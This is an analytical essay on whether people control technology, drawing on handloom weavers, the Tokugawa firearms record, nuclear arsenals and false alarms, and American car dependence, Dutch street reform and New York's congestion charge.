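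In a Cato Institute review of *Power and Progress*, an economic historian objects that the book blames factories for long hours, although people had also worked long hours in fields and workshops, and adds that those who moved to the cities had their own reasons. This fairly defends the migrants' judgement, but it applies less well to hand weavers, whose alternative to the factory had become much worse. In Noahpinion's *Book review*, the economics writer Noah Smith is unconvinced that anyone needs to steer innovation away from automation. The spinning machines support him to some extent, since they saved labour but also created a great deal of work for weavers. A review from CEPR, a think tank in Washington, agrees with the book that power shapes who gains, but stresses that the rich also depend on political power for their share.

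### Who was in control

Factory owners chose to install the machines, though competition left small workshops like Brook's with less choice than the large mills. Parliament repealed the old restrictions in 1809 and rejected the knitters' bill in 1812. These choices were far more deliberate than anything in the spread of farming. But nobody planned the rush into handloom weaving or the poverty that followed.

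How much workers benefited depended on their trade and age. Building labourers did fairly well, and most workers born after 1840 did better than their parents. But a weaver who was 20 in 1806 would have been 54 by 1840, so later wage growth would have helped him little.

Fewer than one man in ten had even an indirect say in Parliament's decisions, and women had none. The workers came close to meeting the test for a loss of collective control, since they understood the harm and tried every means open to them. But Parliament could have given them much of what they wanted, at least for a time. Doing so might have lost Britain some trade, because cotton goods made up about 42 percent of its exports by 1814–16 and foreign weavers would have welcomed the business. On Allen's figures, though, early power looms would have been unprofitable in low-wage countries, so Britain could probably have slowed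 their spread for some years without foreign factories taking its place.

Returning to the handloom became less realistic as the power loom improved. By 1860, a power loom's shuttle crossed about 200 times a minute. Parliament could still change how people worked with the machines, and it did so in 1833 and 1847, when most workers could not vote. Its rules applied to all competing mills, whereas the hosiers who agreed to pay the old prices in 1811 had no protection against competitors who paid less.

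## Firearms in Japan and nuclear weapons

Britain's Parliament could regulate every mill at once, but states that compete in weapons usually have no common ruler. Japan was unusual between the early 1600s and 1853 because its regional lords kept their own armies but were all subject to the Tokugawa shogun, and they had few foreign enemies. The countries that have built nuclear weapons since 1945 have had no common ruler. If Dafoe is right that competition decides which technologies groups keep, restraint should have been much easier in Japan than among these countries.

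### Did Japan give up the gun?

Noel Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth College, made Japan the best-known example of a country that turned away from a powerful technology. Watt's review *A Giant Step Back* (1979) summarises Perrin's account in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese sailors brought two matchlocks, guns fired by a smouldering cord, to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war. By 1575 one army could bring 10,000 gunners to a battle, and about twenty years later the Japanese forces in Korea had 40,000.

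Perrin thought the Japanese began to give up guns in 1603, when the Tokugawa family came to power. The samurai, the hereditary warriors, resented a weapon that allowed a hastily trained peasant to kill a master swordsman. The government took control of gun-making and permitted very little of it. By Perrin's account, guns fell out of use until American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853. He concluded that people can control technology. Watt was not convinced, because Japan had been a closed country enjoying a long peace. Another review, RAIN's *Giving Up the Bomb*, noted that Perrin himself had conceded that Japan was not an exact analogy for the nuclear dilemma.

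Historians of Japan reject the story that the country gave up guns. Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* that when the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered villagers to hand over their weapons in 1588, his officials mainly wanted to stop them wearing swords, which marked a man as a samurai. Villagers kept their guns. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while the samurai had only 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 by 1836.

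Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, found that for much of the Tokugawa period people regarded guns in villages as farm tools. Villagers used them to scare or kill the animals that ate their crops, but not to fight one another. This began to change in the 1840s, when fear of masterless samurai and other armed wanderers led people to treat guns as weapons again.

The Japanese had largely given up shooting at each other. In 1610 the shogun's government threatened to wipe out any village whose people used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Enomoto describes villages that had hundreds of weapons but did not use them for fear of this punishment. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other. Protesting villagers sometimes brought guns, but they fired them as signals. The main exception was the Amakusa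 uprising of 1637–38, in which both sides shot to kill. Officials confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in one domain, and a new lord gave them back in 1639.

Villages handled much of the day-to-day control of guns. One village refused to renew a man's permission to use a gun because his neighbours thought him selfish, and gave the gun to someone they trusted more.

Perrin's account is partly right. The shogunate restricted gun-making from 1607, and at one centre it paid gunsmiths a stipend whether or not they made guns, to keep them from seeking other customers. Production peaked in the middle of the century, well after Japan had supposedly abandoned guns, but then fell steeply. Guns also stopped improving. According to Romanchev's *Guns for the Samurai* (2024), Japanese armies used much the same matchlocks from the 1540s to the 1860s and had about 200,000 of them.

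Japan's rulers did not have to suppress better guns, because samurai did not want them. European armies had moved on to flintlocks, which strike a spark from a flint, but samurai thought these less accurate because the blow of the flint spoiled the aim. That mattered to gunners who prized marksmanship more than massed volleys. Japan was also at peace, so they had no chance to learn in battle that they were wrong.

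### Rearmament after 1853

Some Japanese saw the danger before Perry came. After hearing of Britain's victories over China in the First Opium War, Takashima Shuhan, a Nagasaki official, bought muskets and cannon through Dutch traders and trained about 300 men to use them. The shogunate bought his weapons after a demonstration in 1841, but arrested him the next year for acting without authority. After Perry's arrival, it pardoned him and made him a chief military instructor.

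In 1855 the shogunate planned to make 10,000 guns, according to the University of Tokyo historian Toru Hoya. But foreign models were improving faster than Japanese workshops could copy them. In a test that Hoya cites, twenty men fired 200 shots at a large target 300 yards away. They hit it 32 times with smooth-barrelled muskets and 110 times with the new Minié rifles. At a contest in 1865, an 11-year-old boy with an American breech-loading rifle drove bullets halfway through a metal target that experts with matchlocks mostly missed.

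According to Romanchev's figures, Japan imported roughly 517,000 to 607,000 guns through its main ports between 1863 and 1869, at least two and a half times its stock of matchlocks. The shogunate had allowed purchases in the open ports in 1859 and tried to regain control of the trade in 1863, but by then it was competing with its own lords. People had wanted the guns for use against foreigners, but most were used in a civil war. According to *The Global Weapons Trade and the Meiji Restoration* (Hellyer and Fuess, 2020), Western arms played a significant part in causing that war. The shogunate fell in 1868. Five years later, a new government introduced conscription, which ended the samurai's special place as the country's warriors.

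Japan never gave up guns, so its history is not evidence that a country can give up a useful weapon. It does show that a government can slow a weapon's development for two centuries if it has subdued its rivals at home and has none nearby. Japan changed quickly after 1853, as Dafoe's theory predicts. The more interesting evidence is that villagers owned guns for generations and rarely used them against people. Their restraint resembles the later history of nuclear weapons more than the abandonment Perrin imagined does, although the villagers had a ruler who could punish whoever fired first.

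The shogunate deliberately restricted firearms. The restrictions helped keep the peace, but they also protected the samurai's privileges. Village councils had some say over who could use a gun, but almost none over the wider policy. The rulers who reversed that policy did so quickly, but they lost power.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried to create an international authority over nuclear weapons while it was the only country that had any. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international agency own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy production and have the right to inspect all countries. No state would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, then fewer than a dozen.

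The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks, then agree on controls. The order mattered because each plan would have left one side exposed during the transition. Under Baruch's plan, foreign inspectors would have mapped Soviet mines and factories while the Americans still had their bombs and could decide that the controls were inadequate. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building bombs, as it was trying to do. Two governments that sincerely preferred a world without the bomb could therefore each have refused the other's plan.

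It is far from certain that the United States and the Soviet Union were both sincere. Baruch insisted on removing the veto, although others in the American government thought this would doom the plan, and Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945. At the end of 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not get past a Soviet veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

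### From a dozen bombs to 70,000

The American stockpile grew from about 300 weapons in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960 and peaked at about 31,000 in 1967. The Soviet stockpile passed it in the 1970s. *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, the Federation of American Scientists' regularly updated count, estimates that the world total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025).

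No government had set out to reach such a number. Fear of the enemy explains much of the growth, but the fear was often mistaken. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 missiles that could reach the United States, and the true number was probably even lower, but the American build-up continued. Rivalry between the air force and navy also contributed, because each wanted a large part in any nuclear war. As better photographs of the Soviet Union revealed more targets, planners requested more weapons to hit them.

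By the beginning of 2026 the world total had fallen to about 12,187 warheads, 83 percent below the peak. Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of this fall happened in the 1990s, although officials often credit it to recent treaties. The timing mostly fits the theory that countries can restrain themselves when rivalry eases. However, the American and Soviet leaders agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles in 1987, when few people expected the Soviet Union to collapse. In 1991 both presidents also withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without waiting for a treaty.

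The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they already retired. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). Kristensen and colleagues estimate that number at about 9,745. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, expects that new warheads will soon enter stockpiles faster than countries dismantle old ones.

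### A plan that presidents could barely alter

A country can build too many weapons, and the people in charge of them may also be unable to direct their use. In December 1960 President Eisenhower approved SIOP-62, the first plan to combine all American nuclear forces in one attack. Carried out in full, it would have sent more than 3,000 weapons to about 1,000 targets in the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. Its 14 options mainly reflected how many weapons the military would have had time to prepare. The plan would have hit China even if China had taken no part in the war. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, objected to killing hundreds of millions of Chinese people in that case.

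In September 1961, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy, in a briefing later published by the political scientist Scott Sagan, that the military had designed the plan to be carried out as a whole and that holding back part of the attack would be risky. Planners had spent months timing thousands of flights so that bombers would not fly into one another's explosions, and nobody could redo that work in the minutes a crisis might allow. Kennedy could decide whether to begin the attack, but he had very little control over what it would include.

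Eisenhower wanted a single nuclear war plan because the services were assigning their weapons to the same targets. The plan coordinated the services, but this coordination also made it rigid, without anyone having to disobey him.

Civilians regained some control over the nuclear war plan. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had it rewritten within two years so that a president could spare China or hold back attacks on cities. But Richard Nixon still complained in 1969 that he had no options for a small strike, and he did not order a thorough revision until 1974. Presidents could correct the plan over years of peacetime, but during a war they would have had to use the existing version.

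### False alarms

Governments have also come close to acting on attacks that were not happening. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a huge Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had got into the live warning system. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another false warning.

On the night of 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system signaled that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner only weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were tense. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had to tell his superiors what the signals meant. He doubted that the Americans would start a war with only five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported a malfunction.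 Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

The evidence doesn't establish that Petrov saved the world, though people often say he did. He couldn't launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. But his orders were to pass on what the system reported, and a less sceptical officer would have done so, leaving frightened leaders only minutes to find the mistake.

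### When safety measures cause accidents

Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that adding sensors and checks, a natural response to false alarms, can itself cause accidents. He compared the views of two groups of researchers. One had studied organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers, and credited their training, discipline and backup systems. The other followed the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought that serious accidents were bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and leave little time to intervene. Sagan expected the record of American nuclear forces to support the first group, because those forces had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, but he changed his mind after studying the archives.

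On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, it was wired wrongly and sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed war had begun, and their planes were already moving when an officer drove onto the runway and signalled them to stop.

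The case that best supports Sagan is the crash at Thule in Greenland. The air force kept a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs circling near its early-warning radar there so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could tell commanders whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or a cable had merely failed. In January 1968 a fire broke out on one of these bombers, and it crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The ordinary explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Had the plane hit the radar station, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber at once, which was what they expected to see in an attack.

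The difficulty with backup systems is partly arithmetic. Suppose a sensor misses one real attack in 100 and gives a false alarm on one day in ten years. A country adds a second sensor of the same kind and can choose how to combine them:

| Rule | Chance of missing an attack | Days with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 years |
| Respond if either sensor reports an attack | 1 in 10,000 | about 2 in 10 years |
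| Respond only if both report on the same day | about 1 in 50 | about 1 in 36,500 years |

The second rule suits a government that fears a surprise attack, and the third suits one that fears a mistake. But the figure of 36,500 years is correct only if the sensors fail independently. If two errors can reinforce each other, nobody can calculate how often they will coincide. On 28 October 1962, operators at a radar station in New Jersey were running a test tape of a missile coming from Cuba when a satellite appeared over the horizon. Each signal made the other look real, and the operators reported that a missile was about to hit Florida.

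Todd La Porte, whose work Sagan had criticised, replied in "A Strawman Speaks Up" (1994) that he and his colleagues had described how some organisations avoided accidents, but had never claimed that any could avoid them all. Other critics note that people caught every one of Sagan's false alarms in time. The officer who drove onto the runway was part of a safety system that worked. The military also learned from accidents. After the Thule crash, it stopped routinely flying bombers armed with nuclear weapons, and it later adopted explosives that are much harder to set off by accident.

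Sagan's argument is also difficult to refute, since he can count both disasters and narrow escapes in its favour. But he did show that officers sometimes blamed individuals for problems caused by the system's design, or kept embarrassing incidents quiet, so organisations learned less than they should have from so many warnings. He makes a strong case that the risk was higher than officials believed, but we can't use it to estimate how high the risk was.

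### Did missiles have to become more accurate?

For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed many of the engineers and officials involved. He did not find that missiles had improved along much the same path wherever engineers built them, as they should have if rivalry had fully determined nuclear technology.

Accuracy matters most to a country that wants to destroy the enemy's missiles in their concrete silos. Halving a warhead's miss distance does as much against a silo as making the warhead eight times as powerful, while a miss of a mile makes little difference against a city. The US Navy designed its first submarine missile, Polaris, to threaten cities, so it did not need great accuracy. The air force wanted to hit military targets and paid for more precise guidance. The navy sought greater accuracy only later, after long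 arguments over what its submarines were for. Builders of navigation systems for airliners started from similar technology, but their customers cared more about cost and reliability, so accuracy stopped being the main goal.

MacKenzie concluded that missile accuracy improved because particular people wanted it, raised money for it and persuaded others that it was possible. Engineers who knew the guidance systems best were often less sure of their accuracy than the officials who relied on them. Those officials based their war plans on figures from test flights, which never followed the routes missiles would take in a war.

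This is good evidence against the idea that technology has a logic of its own. It is weaker evidence against Dafoe, who expects people to have a choice wherever the alternatives make their group about equally strong. Either kind of missile could deter an attack, but no government facing a nuclear-armed rival treated having no missiles as equally safe. Only a small number of officers, engineers and politicians made the choices MacKenzie uncovered. A taxpayer who disliked accurate missiles because they might tempt someone to strike first had little chance of influencing those choices.

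### Test bans and countries without the bomb

Ordinary people had more influence over nuclear testing. Tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive fallout, and in the late 1950s scientists in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth to measure how much of it the children had absorbed. Public alarm and fear after the Cuban missile crisis helped bring about the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up all tests except those underground. A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed in 1996, but it has never formally taken effect because several countries that must ratify it have not done so. Even so, the only confirmed nuclear explosions between 1999 and 2025 were six North Korean tests.

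Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. Under the non-proliferation treaty of 1968, nearly every other country has promised not to acquire them. In return, the five countries that had already tested a bomb promised to share civilian nuclear technology and to negotiate towards disarmament. The number also stayed small because the United States and the Soviet Union protected their many allies and pressed them not to build bombs of their own.

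Countries that gave up nuclear weapons are a more demanding test of Dafoe's theory, at least where they had an armed enemy nearby. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, but by then Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the Soviet threat was fading. Ukraine gave up about 1,900 long-range warheads inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. That seems to support the theory, although Moscow had always held the launch codes, and it is uncertain whether Ukraine could have made the weapons usable.

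Sweden is the best counterexample. It was neutral, close to the Soviet Union and technically able to build a bomb. It worked towards one for years, then abandoned the idea in the 1960s after a long public debate, and nobody attacked it. Swedish leaders may have expected American help in a war, but they had no treaty that promised it. Even some exposed countries evidently had a real choice, despite the rivalry.

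### Arms control after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads until it expired on 5 February 2026. Six months after the treaty expired, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Russia had offered to keep observing the limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses reports from February of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months.

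In late September the Russian government said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The three presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and did not commit to reducing their arsenals (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Croucher (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had made the same vow in 1985. A treaty followed that earlier vow two years later.

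There is no clear sign yet of a rush to deploy more weapons. Kristensen and colleagues count 1,796 deployed long-range warheads in Russia and 1,670 in the United States. Both figures exceed the old limit, but they include all the weapons stored at bomber bases, which the treaty counted differently. The two countries had already stopped exchanging data on their forces in 2023, so an increase would now be harder to detect.

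China makes a new treaty more difficult. It has about 620 warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to have about 1,000 by 2030. China has long refused formal talks because its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. If the United States wanted to match Russia and China combined, and Russia wanted to match the United States, no set of numbers could satisfy both. With 1,000 Chinese warheads and 1,500 Russian ones, the United States would want 2,500. Russia would then want 2,500 too, and the United States would want 3,500. The three would have to accept unequal arsenals, as Britain and France have done for decades with a few hundred warheads each.

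### Control or luck

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and leaders deserve some of the credit. After the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman forbade the military to drop another atomic bomb without his permission. Later American presidents accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam without using one. Neither North Korea nor North Vietnam had a bomb, so fear that they would retaliate in kind cannot explain these decisions. Presidents worried about the Soviet response, the reaction of allies and, increasingly, the moral stigma of using such a weapon.

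The record is weaker evidence about accidents. If the risk of nuclear war had been 0.1 percent every year, the world would have had a 92 percent chance of avoiding it for 81 years. At 1 percent, the chance would still have been 44 percent. A tenfold reduction in annual risk thus makes eight decades without nuclear war only about twice as likely. An annual risk of 3 percent fits the record less well, because the chance of avoiding war would have been only about 8 percent. These calculations support few further conclusions because they assume a constant risk, and the true risk was surely far higher in October 1962 than in 1995.

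Leaders seem to have had firm control over the deliberate use of nuclear weapons, but much less over the accidents and misreadings that might have led to their use. McNamara, who took part in the White House discussions during the Cuban missile crisis, later attributed the outcome to luck.

Every country that has nuclear weapons built them deliberately, but very few people made the decision. Truman learned the details of the American project only after he became president. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb without telling the full cabinet or Parliament. Whether the weapons benefited anyone depends mostly on whether they prevented a third world war. They may have, but the major powers also had other reasons to avoid one, including fresh memories of the second. Marshall Islanders, who had no say in the matter, were harmed in pursuit of that possible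 benefit when an American test covered them with fallout in 1954.

Countries have cut their nuclear arsenals further than most people expected in 1986, but no one has found a way to remove the last few hundred weapons safely. Inspectors would have to be sure that nobody had hidden any, since ten secret bombs, which matter little among thousands, would matter enormously if there were no others. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty to prohibit nuclear weapons, but none of the nine countries that have them has joined it.

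## Cars in cities

People can lose control of a technology without military rivalry, as happened with the car in the United States. Cars spread there mostly in peacetime, any town council could regulate them, and a city that restricted them did not have to fear invasion. Yet by the 1960s many Americans could hardly get to work or buy food without a car. The change began with an argument over what streets were for.

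### Who belonged in the street

In 1910, pedestrians, pushcart vendors and children at play shared American city streets with wagons and streetcars. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) reports that most people, including many motorists, blamed drivers who went faster than a horse for any harm they did. In 1906 the typical state speed limit in cities was ten miles an hour. Judges and juries usually sided with pedestrians. When police in Kansas City tried to keep people out of the roadway, some women hit them with parasols.

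Traffic probably killed more than 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, and about three quarters of those who died in cities were on foot. Collingridge used the car as an example of a technology whose harm nobody could foresee while the car was still easy to change. That may be true of smog, but people saw the road deaths at once, while motorists were still a minority.

In Cincinnati, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions in 1923 for a law requiring every car to have a governor that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. Voters rejected the law by 92,427 to 14,012, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati’s Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*. Its opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors. The campaign for the law spent $1,392.66, all of it paid by one manufacturer, who had once hit a four-year-old boy with his car.

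Money alone is unlikely to explain a defeat of more than six to one. The opponents included the city's labour council and its Academy of Medicine, and some of their arguments were reasonable. A car with a governor could still coast downhill at any speed, and visitors whose cars had no governor would have had to stay away. A state law would have reduced the problem with visitors, and in a 1926 survey two thirds of police chiefs wanted governors in their cities. But Cincinnati's voters knew about the deaths, were offered a remedy and rejected it. It is hard to call their decision a loss of control, although the children who played in the street could not vote.

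### The invention of jaywalking

The referendum alarmed car dealers, manufacturers and motoring clubs, who called themselves "motordom". They concluded that cars would be safe from such laws only if people came to think of streets as places for cars. They already had a useful term in "jay walker". A "jay" was an ignorant country person, and since at least 1909 motorists had used the term to complain about people who didn't know how to behave in a city. The New York Times called it "a truly shocking name" in 1915.

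Safety campaigns taught people the word "jaywalker" by embarrassing them. In Syracuse, a man dressed as Santa Claus shouted it at careless pedestrians through a megaphone. Boy Scouts handed out cards explaining what jaywalking was, and a couple in Michigan collected about 15 by crossing wherever they liked. In a New York parade, a slow Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker.

A manufacturers' association also started an accident news service. Newspapers filled in the association's forms with details of local crashes, and the service sent back statistics on who was at fault. Before any forms came back, the organiser had announced that most of the blame would fall on pedestrians. By November 1924, Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, had noticed that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90 percent of accidents.

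Los Angeles turned the new attitude into law in January 1925, when a new traffic code began requiring downtown pedestrians to use crosswalks and obey signals. A traffic commission dominated by the car business had hired a doctoral student, Miller McClintock, to draft it. At first the police mostly blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, so that bystanders would laugh. Within a year, a reporter found that people were obeying the signals, and other cities copied the code.

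Norton shows that people's idea of proper behaviour changed after the car arrived, and that an organised group worked to change it. Claims of reverse adaptation usually lack this kind of evidence. He also follows the people who lost, which Winner complained that constructivist historians didn't do. But he can't separate the effect of the campaign from the effect of fear. Motorists could clear a street simply by driving fast, and parents kept their children indoors because cars might kill them. The historian Scott Bottles argues that in Los Angeles "the public decided" in favour of cars, and the motoring club's own organiser thought the city was already "motor-minded". The campaign probably mattered more in cities where fewer people drove.

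### How cities came to depend on cars

Norton (2008) argues in *Fighting Traffic* that many cities then had to be physically destroyed and rebuilt to suit cars. Each change encouraged the next. Faster roads let people live farther from work, where land was cheaper. Zoning rules separated houses from shops and offices, which put more errands beyond walking distance.

Parking rules spread buildings out further. A common American rule required four spaces for every 1,000 square feet of shop. Each space takes up about 325 square feet, including the lanes needed to reach it, so four take up 1,300 square feet. The car park is therefore larger than a one-storey shop, and anyone arriving on foot has to cross it.

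Meanwhile, the alternatives to driving got worse. Suppose six buses an hour serve a suburb, so passengers who turn up at random wait five minutes on average. If half the passengers buy cars and the company cuts the service to three an hour, the average wait doubles to ten minutes. Some of the remaining passengers then buy cars too. Each person who leaves the bus can make it worse for the others, whereas in Arthur's model of lock-in the losing technology only fails to improve. The new drivers also have a reason to vote for more roads.

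### Why wider roads fill up

Building more motorways does not seem to cure traffic jams, because it leads to more driving. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, used data from 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003 and found that a 10 percent increase in the length of motorway lanes led to about 10.3 percent more driving on those motorways.

But governments may build roads because traffic is already growing. To address this, Duranton and Turner looked at differences in road-building that they could predict from maps of a 1947 motorway plan, the railways of 1898 and the routes of explorers between 1835 and 1850. These influenced where motorways run today, but explorers in 1840 could hardly have chosen their routes based on how much people would drive in 1993.

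A hypothetical city with 1,000 kilometres of motorway lanes shows what their result means for drivers:

| | Lane-kilometres | Kilometres driven per day | Vehicles per lane per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before widening | 1,000 | 10 million | 10,000 |
| 10% more lanes, no extra driving | 1,100 | 10 million | 9,091 |
| 10% more lanes, Duranton and Turner's estimate | 1,100 | 11.03 million | 10,027 |

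Suppose a city pays for 100 kilometres of new lanes, and a woman there will put up with a 30-minute drive to work but not a 40-minute one. When the new lanes cut the trip to 30 minutes, she stops taking the train. Enough other people make similar decisions that the drive soon takes 40 minutes again, and each lane is as busy as before. Duranton and Turner found that this kind of extra traffic came from residents driving more, from lorries, and from people moving to cities with more roads. Little of it came from other roads in the same city.

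The 10.3 percent estimate is approximate. Some of Duranton and Turner's other methods gave figures nearer 7 percent, which would leave each lane in the example about 3 percent less busy. Either way, widening roads does little to reduce congestion. By the same reasoning, persuading some drivers to take the bus frees space for others, and Duranton and Turner found no evidence that cities with more buses had less traffic.

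New lanes, however, explain only a small part of the increase in American driving. Between 1983 and 2003, motorway lanes in the average area grew by 12 percent, which would account for roughly 12 percent more driving, but motorway driving more than doubled. Population grew by about a quarter, and much of the rest must have come from changes in how people lived and worked. The extra trips can still be worthwhile even if the road stays full, since the people making them presumably have somewhere they want to go.

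### What cars cost and what people gain from them

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the World Health Organization's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). They are the leading cause of death for people aged 5 to 29. The 21 percent in the title is the fall in the death rate since 2011. iRAP's *Road deaths fall by 9% globally* points out that the number of deaths fell by only 9 percent, because the population grew. Even so, deaths fell while people added more than a billion vehicles to the roads.

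Miner, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Car harm*, also counted deaths from causes such as air pollution. They estimated that cars and the systems built around them cause about one death in 34 worldwide, and have killed 60 to 80 million people since cars were invented. The review covers harms, so it can't show whether cars have been worth having.

The main benefit of cars is access. Someone who travels at 30 kilometres an hour instead of 15 can reach four times as much land in half an hour, and perhaps four times as many employers, doctors and friends. In 2001 the members of an average American household together spent 161 minutes a day in cars and covered 134 kilometres. Few households could have made all those trips on foot or by bus.

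Economists often infer what people value from what they choose, an approach known as revealed preference. By that standard, Americans clearly valued cars, and the people who moved to cities with more roads may have valued roads too. But a purchase shows only that the buyer preferred a car to the available alternatives. Suppose a man would rate living in a compact town without a car at 10, in a spread-out town with a car at 8, and in the spread-out town without one at 3. If he can afford to live only in the spread-out town, he will buy a car, and his purchase will look the same as that of a neighbour who would want a car anywhere.

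Car sales are therefore weak evidence that people chose car-dependent cities, but they also don't show that most drivers are like this man rather than his neighbour. Homes in walkable American districts often sell at high prices, so some people evidently want more such homes than builders supply. Many others could afford to live in these districts but choose a suburban house with a garden.

### How the Dutch changed their streets

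In the 1960s, Dutch cities were widening streets and demolishing old buildings to make room for cars. More than 400 children died on Dutch roads in 1971, and about 3,300 people of all ages died in 1972. The journalist Vic Langenhoff, whose daughter had died in a crash, wrote an article titled "Stop the child murder", and a protest movement took the title as its name. Its members blocked dangerous streets, closed others so that children could play, and lobbied ministers. During the 1973 oil crisis, the government banned Sunday driving for several weeks, which let people see the streets without traffic.

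In 1976 Dutch law recognised the *woonerf*, a residential street where pedestrians may use the whole width and drivers must go at walking pace. This resembled the American custom that motordom had campaigned against fifty years earlier. The national government also paid for trial cycle routes in Tilburg and The Hague, and cities later joined such routes into networks.

The Dutch road-death rate fell from about 25 per 100,000 people in 1972 to about 4 in 2024, while the American rate fell only from 26 to about 12. Street design doesn't explain the whole Dutch decline, because seat belts, safer cars and better emergency care also saved lives, and Britain has a lower rate than the Netherlands although few Britons cycle. Cycling is better evidence that the Dutch regained some control. They own about nine million cars but make more than a quarter of their trips by bicycle, many of them in places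 where planners had expected cars to take over.

### New York's congestion charge

Since 5 January 2025, most drivers have paid $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at busy times. A charge can reduce congestion even where widening roads doesn't, because drivers still have to pay it after the traffic thins, which discourages others from filling the space.

The MTA, the transport authority that collects the toll, reports in *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) that 11 percent fewer vehicles entered the zone between January and October 2025 and that people drove 7.1 percent fewer miles inside it through September. By October, the toll had raised $468 million after expenses for public transport. Traffic has not risen again so far. According to SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4 percent below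 the same period a year earlier. Entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7 percent, while entries by taxis and app-based cars, which pay a smaller charge per trip, rose by 2 percent.

It is less clear how much faster the traffic moves. The MTA reports a 4.6 percent increase in speed in the zone and on the highways beside it. Slides that the Transportation Research Board published in 2026 put the increase at 1 percent for trips entirely within the district. The city's measure of speed, based on yellow taxis, fell to a record low of 6.5 miles an hour. But a working paper that used Google Maps data estimated that speeds were 11 percent higher than they would have been without the toll. That could be consistent with the MTA's figure if traffic would otherwise have slowed by about 6 percent.

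Supporters of the toll have also overstated its benefits. In its anniversary announcement, *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026), the MTA credited the toll with cutting pollution in the zone by 22 percent. Its own evaluation had found no significant change in the main pollutants around the region. Warren (2026) reports in *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds* that the city's health department later agreed that the toll had made little difference.

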